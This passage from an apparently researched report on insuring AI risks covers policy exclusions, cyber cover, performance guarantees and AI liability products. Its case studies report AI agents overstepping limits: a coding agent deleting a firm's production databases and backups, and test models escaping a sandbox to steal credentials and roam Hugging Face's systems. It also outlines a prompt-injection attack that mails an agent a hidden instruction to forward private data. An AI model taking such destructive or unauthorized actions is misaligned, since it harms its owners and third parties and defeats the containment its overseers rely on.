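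Smaller cases can settle only part of this. A dispute under No. 1 over an ordinary theft by state hackers could show how courts weigh attribution, at a cost of a few million dollars. But no court will say what a major detrimental impact is until a state has suffered something close to one. Insurers and customers could reduce the uncertainty by adding worked examples to the policy, such as how the clause would apply to NotPetya or the attack on Stryker. Lawfare notes an older Microsoft proposal for an independent panel of experts to attribute attacks, and the parties could agree in advance to follow its findings.

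AI insurers have the same reasons to agree on their wording early, but the cyber-war clauses are a poor template for much of what they need to exclude. Whether those clauses apply depends on which state attacked and how badly it hurt another state. Many AI losses will have no attacker, and the parties will argue about whether the model caused the harm, whether the harm was an accident, and whether thousands of bad answers count as one event or many. Mondelez and Zurich disputed, on a smaller scale, whether two strikes by the same malware were one event or two. For AI, the number of events could determine whether an insurer owes one policy limit or several.

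AI insurers have an advantage over the insurers that faced NotPetya because they can see the problem before the largest claims arrive. But this also makes it riskier for them to leave AI unaddressed in their policies. The New Jersey trial judge held it against Merck's insurers that they knew about cyber attacks and left the old exclusion unchanged, and a customer with an AI loss under an older policy can now make the same argument.

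## Silent AI cover and the new AI exclusions

Property insurers bore most of the cost of silent cover after NotPetya, but cyber losses also reached general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover harm they do to others. The two main parts of a standard American general liability policy are Coverage A, which pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, which pays for "personal and advertising injury", including libel, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement in advertisements. A company that had leaked its customers' data could argue that the leak invaded their privacy and was therefore covered. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that businesses successfully claimed cyber losses under older policies because those policies did not exclude them.

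Insurers responded by changing the wording of their policies. According to CSIS, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) published exclusions during the 2000s and 2010s that removed digital losses from general liability policies. ISO belongs to Verisk and writes standard forms that most American insurers use. In 2019 Lloyd's introduced a rule requiring its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, starting with property business in 2020. Leung and colleagues trace the rule to NotPetya. An insurer could comply by adding an exclusion, so the rule removed the ambiguity without ensuring that anyone would sell the cover.

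### The same ambiguity in AI

Older policies cover many AI losses in the same accidental way. A cyber policy could pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in software and technical services, could pay when AI software failed, as Fenwick explains. Libel by a chatbot could fall under Coverage B.

Leung and colleagues think silent AI cover is harder to sort out than silent cyber cover. With cyber, the parties usually ask whether a cyber event caused an ordinary loss, such as a factory shutdown. With AI, they may have to decide whether the AI system caused the loss, was a tool somebody used, was the product that failed, or was merely in the background. For example, a contractor might ask a chatbot what size beam to use, skip the usual check, and build a porch that collapses. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer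 has no reason to separate the chatbot's error from the contractor's carelessness.

The insurer has probably not charged for the chatbot's error, though. Suppose it sells a liability policy for $5,000 and expects $3,500 in claims. If its customers' use of AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million claim, expected claims rise by $1,000 and the loss ratio goes from 70 to 90 percent. The insurer can raise the price by about $1,400 to restore the old ratio, or exclude the new risk. Or it may not notice the change for years, because it records the extra claims as ordinary negligence. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated in a July 2026 report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover.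 The company sells explicit AI cover, so it has a financial interest in a high estimate.

Two published analyses of which AI risks insurance policies cover give very different impressions. One, by the broker Aon and adapted by the Geneva Association, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. Many of these combinations, such as a patent claim under an employment policy, were never covered, although CSIS presents the analysis as a picture of insurers' retreat. In the other, Leung and colleagues looked at 461 combinations of AI threat and insurance product on which insurers had taken a public position. They classed 53 percent as covered, 28 percent as silent and 20 percent as excluded. They treat the share covered as an upper limit because their count includes new AI products and relies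 on marketing material.

### What the exclusions remove

ISO published its generative AI exclusions in 2025, for use from 1 January 2026. Insurers choose whether to add them to a policy. W. R. Berkley, an American commercial insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
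| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm from goods sold or jobs finished) | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims arising out of any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

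ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. This definition clearly includes chatbots and coding agents. It probably leaves out a camera system that only counts cars, though an insurer could argue that a model that returns a credit score also creates a response.

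The words "arising out of" probably matter more than the definition. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts them with narrower wording that excludes only claims "for" a particular loss. An exclusion for claims arising out of AI may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. According to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a contractor who used AI for one estimate and did the rest of the job by hand could lose cover for a later claim on that project. A court could still require a closer link. The New Jersey judges in the Merck case read an exclusion narrowly even though its words could have supported a broader reading.

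Berkley's exclusion is for policies that protect managers, professionals and the people who run employee benefit plans (National Law Review, *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*). Its definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system" (Jones Day, 2026), so it includes more than generative AI. The exclusion also applies if the customer fails to spot content that somebody else made with AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). A finance director who approves a payment after a video call with an AI-generated fake of the chief executive, and then faces a shareholder lawsuit, could therefore lose cover without having used AI.

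The word "alleged" widens the exclusion further. CSIS points out that a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. Plaintiffs have a reason not to mention AI, because they usually want the defendant's insurer to pay, so a careful lawyer might sue over a bad hiring decision and leave the software out of the complaint. Leung and colleagues judged that the Berkley exclusion captures 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. They judged that the ISO forms capture only three, but they warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would capture many more.

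Some insurers have had trouble defining AI. Reuters (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined it as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", and that Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, had defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool produces. Hamilton's exclusion, which Policyholder Pulse quotes, gives as examples ChatGPT, Midjourney, DALL-E and Bard, a name Google dropped in 2024.

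Insurers and customers may also disagree about whether the new forms change anything. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) says that general liability policies were never written with generative AI in mind and that ISO's forms clarify this. It adds that attaching one of the forms will generally reduce cover, because the policies did not exclude AI before. A customer with a loss from 2025 or earlier can therefore argue that if the insurer needed a new exclusion to remove AI losses in 2026, the earlier policy covered them.

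### Filed, approved and in force

In most of the American market, an insurer must file a new form with each state's regulator before using it. By 31 July 2026 insurers had made 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions across the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, according to a review by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports that there were none before mid-2025, that monthly filings peaked at 413 in February, and that 2,369 were in force by the end of July. Bloomberg Law gives 2,369 as the number filed, apparently by mistake.

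An insurer that files one form in thirty states adds thirty to these counts. "In force" means the insurer may now attach the form to policies in that state, not that it has done so. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. According to CSIS, AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion and has said it has no current plans to use it. But the counts leave out surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file their forms.

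*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, explains why insurers file forms that they may never use. Approval takes time and varies by state, so insurers file early to keep the option open. An underwriter may then attach the exclusion only to customers who look risky.

CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from the subsidiaries of large insurers. Insuraviews, which tracks filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41 percent and rejected less than 1 percent in the first months of the year, according to Big “I”. Both figures could be right if more than half of the filings Insuraviews counted were still awaiting a decision. Regulators rarely refused in either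 count. When they did, they usually objected that the wording was too broad, that the definition of AI was missing or inadequate, or that the exclusion conflicted with a new state AI law.

About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a firm's main policy runs out. Suppose a firm has a $1 million general liability policy that is silent on AI and a $10 million umbrella policy that excludes it. If a court orders the firm to pay $3 million because of something its chatbot did, the main insurer pays $1 million and the firm owes the other $2 million. Because its main policy has not changed, the firm may not realise before the claim that it has lost most of its cover for AI.

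Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions may make an insurer's policies less attractive to customers, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI. She still expects insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of policy. According to Bloomberg Law, customers should for now worry more about older exclusions for cyber, data or professional services, which insurers can also apply to AI claims.

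### Why cyber insurers mostly kept AI in

Leading cyber insurers have instead added wording to confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and that a deepfake instruction to send money counts as fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake.

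Insurers probably confirm this cover mainly because AI gives attackers a new way to cause losses that cyber insurers already cover and price. Victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI. An insurer that excluded AI attacks would have to prove that AI was involved, much as insurers that cite a war exclusion have to prove who the attacker was. As more attackers use AI, the exclusion would also remove most of what customers are paying for. Confirming the cover therefore costs the insurer little and helps it win business while prices are falling.

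General liability premiums, by contrast, rarely depend on a customer's software, and AI can add kinds of claim that insurers did not expect to pay. Many general liability policies also cover any injury that occurs during the policy year, even if the victim sues years later, while cyber policies usually cover claims made during the year. A cyber insurer that underprices AI can raise its price at the next renewal, but a liability insurer could still be paying claims in the 2030s on policies it underpriced in 2026.

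Cyber insurers accept AI risk only within limits, however. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a firm with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for AI losses. The wording also confirms cover for attacks but leaves open whether a firm is covered when its own AI causes damage without an attacker.

### An agent with a valid key

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The backups were also lost, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent used an API token, a kind of password for software, that gave it more permissions than it needed. There was no attack and no malware, according to an Infosecurity Magazine opinion article that draws on the founder's public statements.

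If PocketOS claimed on its own cyber policy and the policy paid only for unauthorised access, the insurer could answer that the company had given the agent a valid key. PocketOS could reply that it had authorised the agent to work on its code, not to erase its data. A person who uses a valid key for a forbidden purpose has arguably exceeded their authority, but a court might see the agent as PocketOS's own tool, and a firm cannot break into its own systems. The company's case would be stronger if an outsider had hidden an instruction in a document that the agent read, but Leung and colleagues consider it contested whether this counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

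PocketOS's best option is probably system failure cover, if its policy includes it. Some victims of the CrowdStrike outage relied on this kind of cover. If it extends to an employee's accidental deletion, there seems to be little reason to treat an agent's deletion differently.

PocketOS's customers may also have lost data and sued. General liability insurance probably wouldn't help, because ISO's older exclusions already remove many claims for lost electronic data, and CG 40 47 would remove the rest. A technology errors and omissions policy would be a better fit, unless it contained an exclusion like Berkley's.

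Suppose a firm in this position spends $150,000 rebuilding its data, loses $250,000 in income and owes its customers $600,000. Ignoring deductibles, it might collect $250,000 under a capped system failure clause in its cyber policy and all $600,000 under its errors and omissions policy. If its cyber policy covered only losses caused by an intruder and its errors and omissions policy excluded AI, it would collect nothing, even though it could truthfully have told its bank that it had both policies.

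### Agents that leave a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS recounts that the models stole credentials and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems for most of four days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. In August Meta disclosed a similar escape by one of its models. The UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

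Hugging Face, the victim, has a fairly simple claim. It had not authorised the models' access, so a typical cyber policy should pay for investigators and any lost income. No state was involved, so a war exclusion should not apply. The insurer might object if the policy defines an intruder as a person, but courts tend to resolve such ambiguity in the customer's favour. After paying, the insurer could try to recover its money from OpenAI.

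OpenAI would then turn to its own liability insurers, and its claim would be much harder. Errors and omissions policies usually cover mistakes in work for customers, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and the test was not a service to anyone. General liability insurance requires an accident that injures someone or damages property. National Law Review notes that insurers can argue an AI loss was no accident because the company deployed the AI on purpose. OpenAI intended the test but not the escape, which should help its claim, though stolen credentials are still not damaged property. If the policy contained the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer would also have a strong argument that the loss arose out of generative AI.

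OpenAI's best chance of coverage might be the liability section of a cyber policy, which usually covers harm to others from a failure of the customer's own security. After the incident, a report with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs urged companies to check how their cyber and errors and omissions policies define "user". CSIS explains that if "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions. OpenAI could argue that the agent was a tool and that the relevant mistake was its engineers' failure to contain it.

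The same narrow definition could help PocketOS. If only people can be users, the agent that deleted PocketOS's databases was not an authorised user, and its access was arguably unauthorised even though the key was valid. So a company may want "user" to include its agents for one kind of loss and exclude them for another. It would be safer to ask the insurer to add a sentence covering damage by the company's own agents, whether or not anyone authorised them.

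Later escapes may be harder to insure, because insurance is for losses the customer did not expect. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic's disclosures for its public share sale describe models getting around "network and sandbox restrictions". A developer can warn of a general risk without expecting a particular loss, but an insurer will ask what the developer did about that risk. Insurers are also changing policy wording. Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the break-in.

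### When the model provider is at fault

Firms that rent a model can also lose cover for mistakes that began at their provider because, as Insuraviews' analysts note, the new exclusions don't distinguish between AI that a firm runs and AI that it buys as a service. Some of the wording that confirms cover is also narrower for these firms. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS suggests that this is because an underwriter can check how a customer runs its own model, but can't check a model that the customer itself can't inspect.

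Some insurers also exclude events in which a single AI failure affects many customers at once. This limits how much an insurer can lose from one failure, but it makes a firm's cover depend on how many others are affected. When a faulty model update costs a clinic $300,000, the insurer pays if no one else suffers a loss but may not if the update also hits a thousand other clinics. The clinic can't know whether it is covered until it learns how far the failure spread, and it can do little to reduce the risk of losing cover except choose a less popular model.

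The provider will usually pay very little. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other providers offer comparable terms. A firm that spends $5,000 a month on a model could recover at most $60,000, however large its loss. Copyright claims are an exception, because the big providers promise to protect customers from them, but not from claims over defamation, discrimination or injuries.

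### A step towards cover or a retreat from it

Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk they don't understand might refuse to insure the customer at all. A restaurant that uses a chatbot for bookings is better off with a liability policy that excludes AI than with none. Exclusions can also help create a market, because they push AI losses into separate policies, where insurers can charge for them and record the claims. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer quoted by CSIS who has advised insurers on the exclusions, thinks insurers are repeating what they did with cyber.

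CSIS accepts that each insurer is acting reasonably but objects to the combined effect. It says insurers of cars, workplaces and computer systems eventually covered customers who met certain conditions, whereas most insurers now offer no such terms for AI. Cyber insurance also took about twenty years to become a large market. When ISO removed cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could buy separate cyber cover. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors from insurers that file their forms with the states. Specialist AI policies exist, with limits from $2 million to $50 million according to PYMNTS, so some contractors may find one elsewhere.

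The people who lose most from an AI exclusion may be those the policyholder harms. Suppose a small firm installs a heater by following faulty AI-written instructions, and an injured family wins $1 million in court. Under an ordinary liability policy, the insurer pays the family. If the policy excludes generative AI, the family can collect only what the firm owns, perhaps $100,000, and the firm will probably have to pay its own lawyer as well. Without insurance, the firm has more reason to check the instructions, but only up to the $100,000 it can lose. The exclusion therefore worsens the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes.

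CSIS is less persuasive when it treats uninsured activities as effectively prohibited. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38 percent of commercial contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025. Over the same period, insurers were filing exclusions for the policies those contractors buy. Many contractors probably didn't know about the exclusions, and few may have had one in their own policy. A large uninsured judgment could make them reconsider using AI. Even so, firms seem more likely to keep using AI without cover than to stop, which is worse for the people they might harm.

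Whether the exclusions lead to priced cover depends on the terms on which insurers remove them. Insuraviews' analysts expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a customer discloses and an auditor can check. Underwriters would then learn which systems their customers run and could begin to compare the losses from each. An insurer that uses a blanket exclusion pays no AI claims, but is no closer to knowing what to charge for AI cover at the next renewal.

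## What AI performance and liability policies cover

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. Performance insurance pays when an AI system falls below a stated standard. AI liability insurance pays what a firm owes to people its AI has harmed.

### How an insured guarantee works

The reinsurer Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now sells this cover under the name aiSure, mostly to companies that sell AI software. The vendor promises in its contract to pay the customer if the software fails to meet a certain standard, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor for those payments. Many vendors are start-ups that could not afford to honour such a promise alone. Their ordinary insurance probably wouldn't help, because errors and omissions policies typically exclude liabilities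 that a firm takes on by contract, as Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers* points out. Armilla sells AI liability insurance, so it benefits from this gap.

The promises are narrow. TWAICE, a German company, sells software that estimates the condition of an electric car's battery while it is still in the car. If the estimate is off by more than 2 percent, the customer receives eight times what it paid. Carrier Management (2022) took this to mean eight times the price of the battery. Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter at Munich Re, described it as eight times TWAICE's fee for that battery in an interview for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025). His version is more plausible and would cost far less to insure. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes another Munich Re client, Barkr, which values luxury goods that borrowers offer as collateral and pays the difference if it gets a value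 wrong. If Barkr values a watch at $20,000 and the lender can sell it for only $15,000, Barkr owes the lender $5,000 and Munich Re reimburses Barkr.

A customer makes a claim by sending the vendor proof of the error. The vendor pays, then sends the proof to Munich Re.

Munich Re also insures firms against mistakes by AI that they use themselves. A carmaker that relies on AI for its final inspection could claim, without being sued first, if the system's error rate rose above the agreed level and faulty cars got through. Another version of aiSure covers lawsuits, and Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a university whose rejected applicants say its admissions software discriminated against them.

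Before it offers a policy, Munich Re asks what the system is for, which model it uses and how the vendor measures performance. Its data scientists then look at how the vendor builds, monitors and updates the system, and use past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform. According to Emerj, they calculate a probability distribution for the chosen performance measure and use it to set the guarantee threshold.

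This method requires records that compare the system's predictions with actual outcomes. Mosaic, a specialist insurer that has sold cover with aiSure since early 2026, asks for the same records, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Its examples of possible guarantees include a fraud detector that catches at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions and a valuation model that comes within 10 percent of the final sale price. Mosaic's limit is €15 million. Munich Re's limits go up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report.

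### Pricing a guarantee

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads invoices and guarantees that it will misread at most 5 percent of them over a year. If the error rate is higher, an insurer pays $1 million. The insurer expects an error rate of 4 percent based on past results, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and assumes a normal distribution. The threshold is then (5 − 4)/0.8, or 1.25, standard deviations above the expected rate. The probability of exceeding it is 1 − Φ(1.25), or about 10.6 percent, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

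The fair premium equals the expected payment, 0.106 × $1 million, or about $106,000. To reach the same 71 percent loss ratio as the cyber insurer in the earlier example, the insurer would charge about $148,000.

The price depends heavily on the threshold:

| Guaranteed maximum error rate | Chance of a breach | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 26.6% | $266,000 |
| 5% | 10.6% | $106,000 |
| 5.5% | 3.0% | $30,000 |
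| 6% | 0.6% | $6,000 |

The price depends just as much on the insurer's estimate of the error rate. If the true expected rate is 4.5 percent rather than 4, the chance of breaching a 5 percent guarantee is 26.6 percent, and an insurer that assumed 4 percent has charged well under half the fair price. But if the insurer's tests can tell a 4 percent system from a 4.5 percent one, the better vendor pays $160,000 less for the same guarantee. Good vendors then have more reason than bad ones to buy the insurance, which is the opposite of adverse selection.

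A fixed payment of $1 million also creates a bad incentive, because a customer whose software has misread 4.9 percent of its invoices could gain $1 million by feeding it a batch of smudged ones. Paying in proportion to the shortfall would be better, for example $500,000 for each percentage point above 5, up to $1 million. Most breaches would be slight, so the expected excess over 5 percent is only about 0.04 points and the fair premium falls to about $20,000. Munich Re's usual approach of paying the customer's actual losses has a similar effect.

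The standard deviation of 0.8 points reflects two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from the size of the test. If the true error rate is 4 percent, a test on 600 invoices gives a result with a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96/600), which is 0.8 points. A test on 10,000 invoices would cut this to 0.2 points, and if this were the only uncertainty, a breach of the 5 percent guarantee would be almost impossible. But more testing can't remove the uncertainty about how the system will perform after the test. If that uncertainty alone has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the chance of a breach stays at about 5 percent or higher, however many invoices the insurer tests.

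### When the world changes after the test

Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two ways performance can change. In covariate shift, the system starts to receive inputs, such as invoices in a new language, that differ from those in its training data. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, even if the inputs look the same.

Bärnreuther gave the example of a Munich Re policy on a model that detected credit card fraud. The model had learned that short-notice hotel bookings were a good sign of fraud. When Covid lockdowns came, many honest customers started booking at short notice too. The model flagged more honest payments and missed more frauds, and the vendor could not retrain it quickly enough. Munich Re had "several small losses". Both kinds of change occurred, since short-notice bookings became more common and were also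 weaker evidence of fraud.

A normal distribution fitted to past results would have missed a shock like this. In the invoice example, an error rate of 8 percent is five standard deviations above the average, so the formula gives it almost no probability. A 3 percent chance per year of a shock that size would add about $27,000 to the fair premium. The insurer would have to guess that probability, because the test results contain no such shock.

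Munich Re limits the damage by selling one-year policies and checking how fast a vendor can retrain its model. It also caps its total cover for fraud models, because a new attack method could defeat many of them at once. For cover against copyright claims, it tries to insure clients that use different foundation models. Bärnreuther said insurers could do little about such shared failures except limit how much they cover.

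### Insuring a chatbot's answers

Generative AI is harder to insure this way because many questions have no single correct answer. Munich Re says it can still cover a system if the vendor limits the system to one task, restricts the topics and form of the questions, and agrees on a precise definition of a false answer. The insurer and the vendor then test the system on a representative sample of questions. Munich Re pays if someone suffers a loss and the system has fallen below the agreed standard.

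Because both conditions must be met, a policy may not cover the loss from a particular AI error. For example, one airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline's rules did not allow, and a court made the airline honour it. Suppose the airline had insured a guarantee that the chatbot would be wrong in at most 5 percent of conversations, and the actual rate was 4 percent. The insurer would owe nothing, because the error rate was within the guarantee.

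Liability insurance could cover a single mistake, such as an airline's chatbot wrongly promising a customer a discount. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists financial loss to others from AI errors and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). But if a court orders the airline to honour the discount without finding that the customer lost anything else, the insurer could argue that the discount is a cost of doing business. Bärnreuther pointed out that the loss would be much bigger if the chatbot made the same promise to many people. At €500 each, 100,000 discounts would cost the airline €50 million. The insurer and the airline might then argue over whether this was one event or 100,000. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to define in the contract when several losses count as one.

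### The liability policies

Armilla is a Canadian managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies while other insurers pay the claims. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes Armilla's first policy, from 2025, which covered legal costs and damages when an AI system failed to perform as intended. The insurers behind it included Chaucer, which works through Lloyd's. Armilla (2026) raised the limit to $25 million per customer and described the new policy as covering "all risks". According to FF News, the new policy added cover for general liability, breaches of AI regulations, and data leaks and privacy violations that involve no break-in. An all-risks policy covers whatever it does not exclude, so a buyer learns more from its exclusions than from its list of covered losses.

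Testudo, another managing general agent backed by Lloyd's, began selling AI liability cover to mid-sized companies in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents, including false answers, copyright infringement and leaked data. Leung and colleagues report that AIUC ties this cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it developed for AI agents.

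AIUC-1 addresses one weakness of early cyber insurance by having auditors check customers' claims, where insurers often relied on answers to a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, recommend that insurers use audit reports to speed up their own assessments, and that outside bodies accredit the auditors. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

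AIUC has mixed incentives because it both writes the AIUC-1 standard and sells the insurance. A lax standard would bring in more customers but also more claims. Managing general agents such as AIUC usually earn commission, while the insurers behind them pay most of the claims, so AIUC may have less reason to avoid claims than an insurer that uses its own money. The insurers behind AIUC therefore have good reason to check the standard themselves. Nobody can say whether AIUC-1 reduces risk without figures on how often certified and uncertified AI agents cause losses.

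Other policies are more specialised. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB has sold AI liability cover to small businesses since March 2026. In the same month, Marsh and Apollo, a Lloyd's insurer, announced an insurance programme for Uber's self-driving cars. Coalition, a cyber insurer, added cover for the cost of responding to a deepfake. This doesn't necessarily include money that a deepfake tricks an employee into sending. Cover for that loss may depend on the firm's crime policy.

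### The study of 55 threats

To map what these products cover, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, from false answers and biased decisions to malicious add-ons for agents, with 26 insurance products. Fourteen were new AI products or additions to existing policies, six were older types of policy, and six were exclusions. Three people independently marked each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded, or without a public position, using the same evidence. Language models helped them find sources and check for consistency. When the three disagreed, they discussed the case and chose the more cautious answer if they still could not agree.

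They found no public position for 969 of the combinations, about two-thirds. Of the other 461, they marked just over half as covered. Insurers mostly specialised in different risks. Munich Re, for example, focused on falling performance, and Armilla on false answers. The number of threats each insurer publicly claimed to cover also varied widely.

| Product | Main subject | Threats covered, out of 55 |
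|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | 44 |
| Coalition's AI addition to its cyber policy | Attacks and security failures that involve AI | 41 |
| Armilla | Errors and harmful outputs | 30 |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized firms | 22 |
| Apollo | Autonomous vehicles and agents | 16 |
| aiSure | Performance below a guarantee | 12 |

These counts come from insurers' public statements, mostly product pages and press releases, not from the contracts. If a page named hallucinations, Leung and colleagues counted them as covered, though the contract might cap those losses at a tenth of the policy limit or set conditions that few claims meet. A broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" could count towards many threats. Leung and colleagues warn that a study of actual contracts would find much less cover. The table therefore can't show that AIUC's policy would pay more often than aiSure,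 which lists few threats but has a measurable test for payment.

The totals also depend on which threats Leung and colleagues chose to count. Ten came from a single draft list of risks from agent add-ons, and several of these overlap with other threats in the study.

Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covered one of the most serious threats, in which an attacker turns an AI agent against its owner. This is easy to do if the agent can read private data, reads material from strangers, and can send messages out. For example, an attacker can email the agent a hidden instruction to forward the data. Leung and colleagues recommend that firms remove one of these three abilities before seeking insurance. An insurer could make that a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with some security controls.

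A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between what insurers covered and what had gone wrong. Seven products covered falling model performance, for which there were no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type. The mismatch may be due more to which incidents become public than to insurers' choices. Munich Re's fraud-model losses were small and probably never made the news, whereas a deepfake that costs a company millions does.

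### Few claims so far

Munich Re's fraud-model losses are the clearest public evidence that an AI policy has paid out. Dennis Bertram, who runs AI underwriting at Mosaic, said this type of cover has claims experience but gave no figures. Leung and colleagues found no published loss records for any of the AI products they studied, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years. Michael Daum of Allianz said in the company's *AI Risk* that the claims picture was "still relatively calm", but added that AI probably plays a part in many claims where nobody can prove it.

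Cyber insurance also started slowly, but breach notification laws increased demand for it. Demand for AI cover comes less from new laws than from customers who want reassurance before they buy AI products. According to an opinion article by Trout and colleagues, after Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect its customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, its larger rivals made similar promises, and smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could do the same. Trout and colleagues argue that vendors who need insurance to win contracts will have to adopt the safeguards that insurers require. This is plausible for start-ups, but Microsoft's promise was believable without insurance.

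Today's AI insurers also examine the product more closely than early cyber insurers did, but this takes time. Seven years after Munich Re's first AI policy, Bärnreuther said his team still assessed every case individually. Cyber insurers found it hard to keep strict checks when rivals asked fewer questions, and AI insurers may face the same pressure. In 2026 the broker Marsh told leading insurers that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI from their ordinary policies. If brokers succeed in keeping AI in those policies, many firms will get AI cover from general liability underwriters who don't test models at all. Bärnreuther thought this could happen if AI losses stay small and insurance stays cheap, but that large losses would push AI into separate policies, as happened with cyber.

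### Why narrow risks are easier to insure

Munich Re describes its AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. A fraud detector handles thousands of attempted frauds a day, so an insurer can measure the detector's error rate before selling a policy and check the estimate soon afterwards. An insurer with 100 independent guarantees like the invoice reader's would expect to pay out on about eleven a year, give or take three, and would learn within a few years whether its prices were badly wrong. The contract also caps its loss on each guarantee.

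An insurer can learn little from tests or claims about how likely a rare disaster is. Suppose an AI system might cause a $1 billion loss. If the chance is one in 1,000 per year, the fair annual premium is $1 million, and if it is one in 10,000, the fair premium is $100,000. An insurer could wait for centuries without learning which estimate was right.

But performance losses aren't always small. Bärnreuther mentioned a company that lost more than $300 million because its model kept overvaluing houses after prices had started to fall. Each mistake was modest, but the model repeated it on house after house until somebody noticed. An insurer can cap its own loss with a policy limit, leaving the firm to bear the rest.

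### What insurers ask of the model's developer

Many insured products run on a foundation model that another company built and can change at any time. Munich Re asks for closer monitoring of these products. If it expects the underlying model to get worse, it can suspend the guarantee, loosen the threshold or charge more. The vendor and its customers bear the effects of all three, and the developer owes the insurer nothing. A customer could lose its guarantee just when the software became less reliable. Trout and colleagues go further and advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the model provider until they can assess them. They also want insurers to work with developers to monitor customers' use of AI.

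An insurer could still influence developers through its prices. If one developer warned customers well before each update, the insurer might reduce its standard deviation for the invoice reader from 0.8 to 0.6 points. The fair premium would fall from $106,000 to about $48,000, and a vendor might switch developers to save the difference. If enough vendors did, developers would have a reason to make their models more stable. But the insurer would reward only what affects its own claims. It would not lower the premium if a developer guarded its weights well or trained its model to refuse to help make a pathogen, since neither changes how many invoices the software misreads.

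## Whether cyber insurers made firms more secure

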